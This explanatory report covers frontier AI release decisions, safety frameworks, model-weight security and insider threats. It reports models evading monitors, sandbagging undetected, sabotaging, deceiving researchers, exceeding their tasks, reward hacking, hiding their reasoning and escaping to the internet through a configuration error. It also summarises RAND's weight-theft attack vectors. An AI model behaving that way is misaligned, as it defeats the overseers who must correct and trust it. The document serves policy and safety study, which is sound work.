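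A company first has to establish how serious a finding is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed weaknesses in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown weaknesses. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system. It produced one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

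OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It therefore had to guard against criminals using the model to attack well-protected systems, and against the model attacking those systems without being asked. The risk of the model attacking without being asked exists inside the company as well as outside it.

To fix the problems found in testing, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop any task that looks unauthorised.

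The company then tested again, repeating old jailbreaks and giving models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The models had a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, although a model would also score zero if it recognised the trap.

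Some risk always remains, and the company has to judge whether it is acceptable. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, down from 41% for Sol. That would be far too many if refusals were the only barrier. If filters stopped nine in ten jailbreak requests and failed independently of the refusals, fewer than 1% would get through both. But a good disguise may fool both. OpenAI decided that its safeguards together "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

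The last step is approval. At OpenAI, internal safety leaders in the Safety Advisory Group review the safeguards. The group can recommend a release, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

When OpenAI put Astra on sale on 3 September, it disclosed some problems it had not fixed. Its safety overview said that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because these results came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. Without those instructions, Astra broke safety restrictions less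 often than Sol.

### What a safety framework requires

A safety framework is meant to settle how a developer will respond to test results before anyone has seen them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to such harm, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

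OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, covers harms such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. For hacking, weapons and loss of control, it sorts models into three tiers. In biology, for example, a Tier 2 model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole process without a person if it has the right equipment. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless further safeguards bring the risk down.

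A high test score doesn't prove that a model has a dangerous ability, so OpenAI looks at other evidence, such as expert red teaming and outside evaluations, before it assigns the model to a tier. When it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had. This is a sensible precaution, but a low score can help rule out a dangerous ability only if the model did its best. That is harder to assume because Astra can underperform undetected.

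The company also has to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. It treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, since better tools and techniques may bring out more later. For its most capable models, it decides at least every six months whether to update the published assessment.

The weak point of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is vague words such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently". Two people could apply the same rule to the same test results and reach opposite decisions. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so commits the company to little. OpenAI started rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra approached the Critical level, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its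 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The argument for the change was that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals get ahead. Anthropic still compares models with risk thresholds, as it did for Mythos 5.2 in biology. It also says it may hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage, but this is not a firm promise and leaves the decision to the company.

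### Release, restriction, delay and cancellation

In the mildest cases, the developer fixes the problem and then releases the model. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days after correcting the missing refusals that SecureBio had found.

A company can also release a model to selected users only. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations in the Glasswing programme because of the model's hacking ability. Defenders could then use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable. OpenAI's Daybreak programme and Google's access scheme for vetted defenders work on the same principle. Futurum Group points out that ordinary business customers therefore get less capability than the companies know their models have. Restricted access works only if the company can keep everyone else out, and unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview.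 Anthropic later put Fable 5, a model of similar ability, on general sale with extra safeguards.

OpenAI said in early August that it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model might be at the Critical level. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it had paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back some larger runs for future versions until 28 August. When Astra launched, OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a flagged task might wait for the user's approval in ChatGPT but would stop if it came through the programming interface.

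OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026 and was supposed to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September the company said it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The two are closely related, because the same persistence that is useful when an agent meets an error is dangerous when someone denies it permission.

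*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises more serious findings from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Some outlets called the decision a cancellation and others a delay. Both are fair, since OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

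Such decisions may become more common. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before they reach the public. Before a public release, the company also examines alerts from employees' use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports OpenAI's view that requiring stronger evidence slows releases but gives the company more confidence to go ahead. Constantin put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

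### Why publishing the weights raises the bar

OpenAI could release Astra with imperfect refusals because it also had filters, monitored accounts and could withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses nearly all of these protections, and users can remove the refusals too. Publishing the weights is therefore about as risky as releasing the model with no safeguards. A model with Astra's hacking ability probably could not meet OpenAI's own conditions for release if its weights were published.

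Because the developer can't recall the files, it also has to estimate what people will be able to do with them years later, with better tools and more computing power. It should therefore test the most dangerous version that a capable user could make. That means removing the refusals, retraining the model on specialised material about biology or hacking, connecting it to good tools and giving it many attempts. OpenAI did much of this before publishing its gpt-oss models. The developer should also measure how much work it takes to remove the safeguards, since a safeguard that an attacker can remove in an afternoon provides little protection.

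Developers then need to compare the results with those of models people can already download. If an equally capable model is freely available, publishing another may add little danger. This argument is reasonable for any single release, but it can let risk build up in small steps as each developer cites the previous developer's release.

The case for publishing weights is strong when a model is well below the dangerous thresholds. Published weights give users privacy, let researchers study the model more closely, and let security teams do legitimate work that a hosted model refuses. Users also keep access if a company closes their account or withdraws the product. These benefits are certain and widespread, so the developer needs evidence of a serious additional risk to justify withholding the weights. But once tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the harm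 from one bad decision could outweigh the benefits of many good ones.

### How fully system cards describe the tests

People outside a company can judge its release decision only if they know how it tested the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report for some test, but only eight of those were met fully. No report met the remaining seven.

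The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met five of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have changed the company's conclusion. Mowshowitz made the last complaint again in November 2026, about Mythos 5.2.

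Missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggested no progress. But when SecureBio, which designed the test, used a harder version that required every correct answer to a question instead of just one, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three.

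The study covers only three reports, all from before STREAM existed, and leaves out red teaming and experiments with human participants. McCaslin helped create the standard, and applying it takes some judgement, although the companies could object to their ratings before publication. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report at the time was probably worse. Security justifies some gaps in the reports, but a company can usually hide the dangerous part of an example question and still show what kind of question it is.

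### Can a company judge its own results?

The main criticism of this process is that the company that wants to sell the model also decides whether it is safe. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. They found little independent oversight, unclear rights to veto a release, and companies measuring risk relative to their competitors.

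In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its rules that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Changes among the company's safety staff raised further doubts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed several departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the former head of safety systems.

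Yet companies do hold models back. Within six months, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed one flagship model and cancelled its successor. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She thinks a company should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than wait for a fixed period.

These cases disprove the strongest form of the criticism, that commercial pressure always wins, but they don't show that the companies usually make the right decision. The delays lasted weeks, and when OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face intrusion, and it announced the cancellation a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they saw similar results and released the model anyway.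 An outside body with the power to stop a release would provide better evidence, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given one that power.

### Models kept for internal use

A company may decide that a model is too dangerous to sell but continue to use it internally. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would put profit first. Anonymous accounts can't establish how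 common these views are, but neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI pointed to its stricter requirements.

Tests before release can't deal with the risks of internal use, because the company may never release the model. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, for example. Employees may also use a model with fewer filters than customers get, and with access to the company's systems. Since system cards normally accompany a launch, outsiders may not know what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight.

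Staff told Mills about two technical problems that make such models harder to control. During reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Some of the most advanced internal models also hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, which makes the monitors that read it less reliable. The companies still have strong reasons to keep using these models. For example, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with help from an unreleased version of Claude.

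Checks for internal models therefore have to start earlier. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. During research, the company has teams of models try to escape their closed environments, and it automatically pauses the work if one reaches the internet. EconoTimes reports that a system called Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

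OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. The public depends on the companies to disclose such events. OpenAI's employees can propose disclosing an incident, but disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that also advises on releases.

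## Protecting model weights from theft

A developer that keeps a dangerous model private relies on nobody stealing a copy, because the developer's filters and account monitoring work only on computers it controls.

### Why thieves would want the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the weights, the thief needs only computers to run them on and knowledge of the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. RAND estimated the computing cost of running a model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, which are the word fragments a language model reads and writes. At that price, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of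 output.

Keeping a model's architecture secret is weak protection once the weights are stolen. Many engineers need to know the architecture, one of them could memorise it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes cases of cyber misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which Anthropic disrupted. It found no malicious activity of this kind on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. If a thief ran a stolen copy of Mythos, Anthropic would have no account to close, and the thief could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

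RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Bengio and colleagues later found no confirmed theft of weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because the best attackers are the least likely to be caught. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

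A developer that plans to publish its weights has the same problem until it does.

### RAND's 38 ways to steal a model

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. They listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to become practical, or if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public.

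| Group | Number | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting weaknesses that have a patch, weaknesses that are known but not fully patched, single unknown weaknesses ("zero-days"), or a large stock of zero-days |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff; guessing or cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; turning limited access into wider access |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; faulty code; stolen secrets that the system depends on |
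| Going around the main defences | 3 | Wrong settings; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Existing weaknesses in machine learning software; sabotage of its supply chain; prompts that make a system run code; model extraction; distillation |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Crossing into a network with no outside connection; reading signals that equipment leaks, such as radio emissions; wiretaps |
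| Physical access | 7 | Reaching sensitive machines; planting devices; reaching equipment elsewhere; evading locks and guards; breaking into protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising services and equipment, outside code, or vendors that hold information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired; pressure through the organisation; access that the organisation itself has approved |

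A real theft would combine several of these methods. For example, an attacker might trick an engineer into revealing a password, use it to gain wider access, and then find a copy of the weights left on a test server. Many of the methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Strong defenses against one group of attacks don't make up for weak defenses against another. A bribed technician can steal weights from a company whose software is perfectly patched, and loyal staff can't protect a copy they've forgotten. The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and least about physical attacks, spying and leaked signals, which fewer people have studied or carried out. They also agreed that nobody could be sure how well the AI-specific attacks would work.

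### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the attackers' skill and resources. Each of its security levels describes a system that can probably withstand attacks in the capacity with the same number. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
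| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication, software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, well-protected encryption keys, tracking of copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
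| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, audited hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, mathematically verified key hardware, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

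The number of security layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again from SL4 to SL5 because a state may have zero-days that defeat any single layer. The extra layers help only if they fail independently, so three layers that one administrator can switch off count as only one.

RAND asked the experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each kind of attacker so that it could decide which measures belonged at which level. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has prepared only for criminals may therefore never have considered these eight.

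The numbered levels are approximate. RAND calls its lists a source of information, not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and a company could protect itself equally well in a different way. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand most top-priority attacks.

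### What each defence stops

**Keeping fewer copies** reduces the risk that someone steals the weights from a forgotten test server. During development, people may want copies for training, research, testing and customer service, and the weights are only as hard to steal as the least protected copy. RAND advises keeping every copy on a small number of monitored systems. Other controls depend on this because a company can't monitor a copy it doesn't know about. Anthropic's cloud settings block anyone from writing weights to storage outside its protected area, according to the company's February 2026 risk report.

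**Narrow interfaces** let people use the weights without being able to read them. A researcher studying how a model answers questions doesn't need the file that contains the weights. If the only route to the weights is a small program that accepts questions and returns answers, a thief who steals the researcher's password can ask questions but can't simply copy the model. The program has to be small because every extra function could contain a weakness. Narrow interfaces also reduce the number of employees and contractors who could take the weights.

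**Encryption** makes a stolen file useless without its key. Encrypting stored weights protects against someone who takes a disk, and encrypting them in transit protects against someone who taps the cable. But a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and an attacker who controls the machine could then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the weights inside a protected part of the hardware that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator can read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this as the next step, although the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Confidential computing doesn't help if the thief obtains the keys or if the program inside the protected area outputs the weights on request.

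**Hardened hardware** replaces software for enforcing a company's most important rules at SL4, because a state may have a zero-day for the software. RAND recommends developing an AI version of the hardware security module, a device that banks and others use to perform calculations with encryption keys without ever releasing them. Other hardware measures block leaked signals. For instance, an SL5 system takes the same time over every calculation so that an observer can't learn anything from the delays.

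**Supply chain checks** look for weaknesses in things the company buys or downloads. At SL3, RAND calls for companies to monitor everything from software to air conditioners. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on employees' devices, which blocks malicious software however it got there. This would not stop an approved program whose supplier had been compromised, so higher levels also require companies to check their suppliers and, eventually, to strictly limit who can supply them.

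Several of Anthropic's other controls limit what an attacker can do with stolen credentials. Staff log in with physical security keys that work only on the genuine site, only approved devices can reach systems that hold weights, and a second employee must approve requests for access. Anyone using a privileged cloud account must log in again every hour. An attacker with valid credentials still can't carry out sensitive operations from outside the approved network locations.

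### How limits on outgoing data slow a thief

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. A spy can memorise a password or photograph a blueprint, but a leading model takes up terabytes. If the developer limits how fast data can leave, a thief who has beaten every other defence still has to wait for the weights to transfer.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a 1-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the time needed to send it.

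| Speed of the connection | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A thief could steal the weights in one evening at 1 gigabit per second, but at 10 megabits per second the transfer would have to go unnoticed for more than a week.

These figures assume that the thief takes the whole file, uncompressed, over a single connection used for nothing else. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could round each weight to half a byte and finish in half the time. But Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", and 3 terabytes would take about 28 days at 10 megabits per second.

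The most important assumption is that the thief uses only one connection. A company that serves millions of customers has many connections to the outside. If a thief controlled 100 of them, each limited to 10 megabits per second, and sent a different hundredth of the file through each, the theft would again take 2.2 hours. The company therefore has to limit the total transfer rate as well as the rate of each connection, or keep its machines separate enough that breaking into one doesn't give access to the others.

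A strict limit on outbound bandwidth is possible because text takes up little space. At about 4.5 bytes per token, a 10-megabit connection can carry nearly 280,000 tokens a second, enough to send 50 tokens a second to each of more than 5,000 people. Images, video and software take up far more space, and engineers sometimes have good reasons to move large files. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said it would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use.

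Slowing a theft helps only if someone notices it. One warning sign is a connection that normally carries answers to customers but is suddenly full day and night, or is sending data to an unfamiliar address. The company can also compare the amount of data leaving a server with the number of tokens the model produced. If the server sent 100 gigabytes in a day but the answers came to only 20, the other 80 were something else. Another warning sign is someone reading the whole weights file on a server that should already have the model loaded.

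A careful thief who hid the data in 1% of the traffic on a 10-megabit connection would need about two and a half years to send 1 terabyte, and by then the model would be long out of date. The best argument for the limit is that it forces a thief to choose between sending data fast enough to be noticed and finishing too late.

Even with a bandwidth limit, the company has to respond in time. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and in nine days a thief with a 10-megabit connection could send 97% of the file. The limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so an SL5 system has equally strict rules for what people may carry out of the room.

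### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). At that level, a company should be able to keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said the companies were "not even fully" at SL3.

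Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the precise level, because an outside assessor can't see whether a control works as described or whether the company has others that it keeps secret. The assessed level could therefore be too high or too low.

However, Anthropic's own documents support the broader conclusion. The company protects its stronger models under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is different from RAND's SL3. In its February report, Anthropic said this standard was meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company or about ten other groups with similar resources. It was also not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary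 access.

RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders, including disgruntled employees, but that last exclusion leaves out the people with the best opportunity to take the weights. By its own account, then, Anthropic doesn't aim to meet all of SL3 under this standard, which is consistent with a rating just below SL3.

The security blog ai.rud.is reviewed Anthropic's 186-page risk report in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). According to the review, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not stop states with new chains of zero-days and said that no other leading developer could either. Anthropic listed ten security controls but redacted the caveats on six without identifying which six. Keeping weaknesses from attackers is sensible, but it leaves outside readers unable to tell how much protection the controls provide.

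Anthropic also expects the problem to become more difficult. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. As a company makes it harder to misuse or copy a model through its ordinary service, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

Less public detail is available about OpenAI. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes encrypted checkpoints and tighter isolation, but neither measure is enough to establish a security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts leading companies at roughly SL3, so the Financial Times account isn't an outlier. Similar criticism appeared in June 2024, when The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had found poor protection against espionage at some top laboratories. Gladstone had spoken to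 insiders at companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every policy it reviewed commits the developer to protecting more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. But OpenAI already classes GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking, and if the December account is right, its protection is still designed mainly to stop criminals.

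### What SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for an internet-connected model using products then on the market. A developer can keep an offline model's weights on a network with no outside connection. But to serve customers, it has to let questions in and answers out, and an attacker can try to exploit either path.

RAND therefore recommended starting work on physical limits on the data that can leave machines holding weights, hardware that lets people use a model without releasing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. It thought that developing and installing such measures might take about five years, so they would not be ready until about 2029 even if everyone had started immediately. They would probably also require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it is investing heavily in stronger protection, but that doesn't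 indicate how close it is to SL4 or SL5.

Even protecting weights at SL5 would leave other secrets exposed. A new training method may fit on a page, so limiting outgoing data would not stop its theft. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. RAND has since extended its framework to such "algorithmic insights", listing 44 attack vectors and defining five security levels for them. It considers insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and documents.

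### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. The copier sends the model thousands of requests, records the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The new model has its own weights but behaves like the original on the copied tasks. RAND lists distillation separately from model extraction, in which an attacker uses the model's answers to work out its actual weights.

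| | Theft of weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | The exact model | Another model with some of its abilities |
| What the copier needs | A way into protected systems | Access to the service, a model to train and the computing power to train it |
| Where the developer can detect it | Storage, networks and staff access | Customers' accounts and requests |

Defences against weight theft mostly don't apply to distillation, because the developer sends out the model's answers on purpose. Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and they make a real difference to a model's performance in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. At 10,000 tokens per transcript and 4.5 bytes per token, 10,000 transcripts would total about 450 megabytes. Sending them over a 10-megabit-per-second connection would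 take six minutes, compared with more than nine days for the weights.

Developers can limit the number of requests from one account, a measure RAND includes at SL3, but someone determined to copy the model can spread requests over many accounts. Developers can also make the answers less useful for training a copy. The reasoning a model writes as it works is especially valuable because it shows how to reach an answer. Anthropic gives users a summary of this reasoning instead of the original. It also uses a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to shorten the comments Fable 5 makes between tool uses.

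To test these measures, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from its service. According to ai.rud.is, models trained on the protected transcripts improved clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. For a few days after Fable 5's launch, a fault also made the shortening of comments less effective on one part of the service. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get around them. The defences also affect honest users, who see less of how the model reached its answer.

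Protecting weights achieves less if rivals can get most of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers its public service gives. But distillation can copy only what the service gives out. Filters that block detailed answers about weapons also keep those answers out of the copier's training data, while a thief with the weights could remove the refusals and get everything. Outsiders also cannot distil a model that the company keeps entirely internal, so theft remains the main risk for the most dangerous models.

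### Should stronger security be compulsory?

Stronger security slows work. Rosen said it would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access, which could delay model development (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). An engineer on an isolated network can't simply download a new tool. At SL5, staff might not be allowed to connect an outside device even to repair a critical fault in a product customers are using.

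RAND's experts disagreed most about the most expensive measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or impossible. Good interfaces would ease this disagreement, since people who can use the weights without reading them lose little by giving up direct access. But these interfaces take money and time to build, and the cost rises steeply with each security level.

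A company left to itself will probably spend too little on protecting its model weights. It pays the full cost of security and loses time to its rivals, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "could do a lot more" and should be required to. A common requirement would also remove a careful company's fear of falling behind careless rivals, at least those subject to the same law.

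The potential harm from stolen model weights has also grown. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A state that stole a model capable of such discoveries might be able to repeat them.

The case against a requirement depends partly on how long the protection would remain useful. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can use, is as capable as Mythos 5. If so, a thief would gain little by stealing Mythos 5, and money spent protecting it would be better spent defending the systems it could attack. This is one person's judgement about one model, and it doesn't apply to models well ahead of anything published. But it suggests basing the required security level on how much more a model can do than those already available, instead of applying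 SL4 to every product.

A law also can't sensibly demand SL5 before anyone knows how to achieve it for a model connected to the internet. Because experts disagree about which measures are most effective, a long checklist could make companies spend heavily on the wrong ones. It would be better to specify which attackers a company must withstand and then test whether it can. Governments could help by providing classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, which Rosen argues would benefit companies.

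RAND's SL4 already includes regular manual and automated attempts to steal the company's own weights. If outside specialists made those attempts with proper access to the systems, the results would answer Anthropic's objection to the December reviews and give regulators better evidence than a list of controls.

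## Safeguards against insiders

Locks and encryption keep outsiders away from a model's weights, but some employees have to work with them every day. An insider threat programme is the set of checks a company runs on people it already trusts. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised such a programme, yet Anthropic's main security standard does not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders".

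Insiders can cause harm without intending to. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues note in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that the US government's definition covers people who do damage "wittingly or unwittingly" through access they legitimately hold.

### Five kinds of insider

Some insiders steal files for personal gain, perhaps to start a company or impress a new employer. Their jobs usually give them a legitimate reason to open the files, so the theft looks like ordinary work until the files leave the company.

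A recruited or coerced employee acts for someone else, such as a foreign intelligence service. Some recruits apply for the job to do this. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic said it expected to remain a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". Anthropic also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

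Careless employees are probably the most common insider threat. Anthropic had two such accidents in March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A wrong setting in its publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview earlier than planned, and the company later exposed the source code of its coding tool. Background checks would not have prevented either accident.

An insider may sabotage a company's work instead of stealing it, for example by tampering with a model's training data. A company that watches only for files leaving its network would miss this.

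Contractors may do the same work as employees, but another firm hires and vets them and may own their computers. The developer may not learn that a contractor has changed jobs. These kinds of insider overlap, since a foreign intelligence service could pay a contractor to sabotage a model.

### The programme, from hiring to departure

Vetting starts before an applicant gets any access. The company confirms the applicant's identity, talks to past employers and asks about outside businesses or other conflicts of interest. These checks can catch a false identity or an undisclosed second job, but not a plan that someone forms after being hired, which is why the US government continuously vets people who hold security clearances. A private company has less information to work with because it can't search intelligence files.

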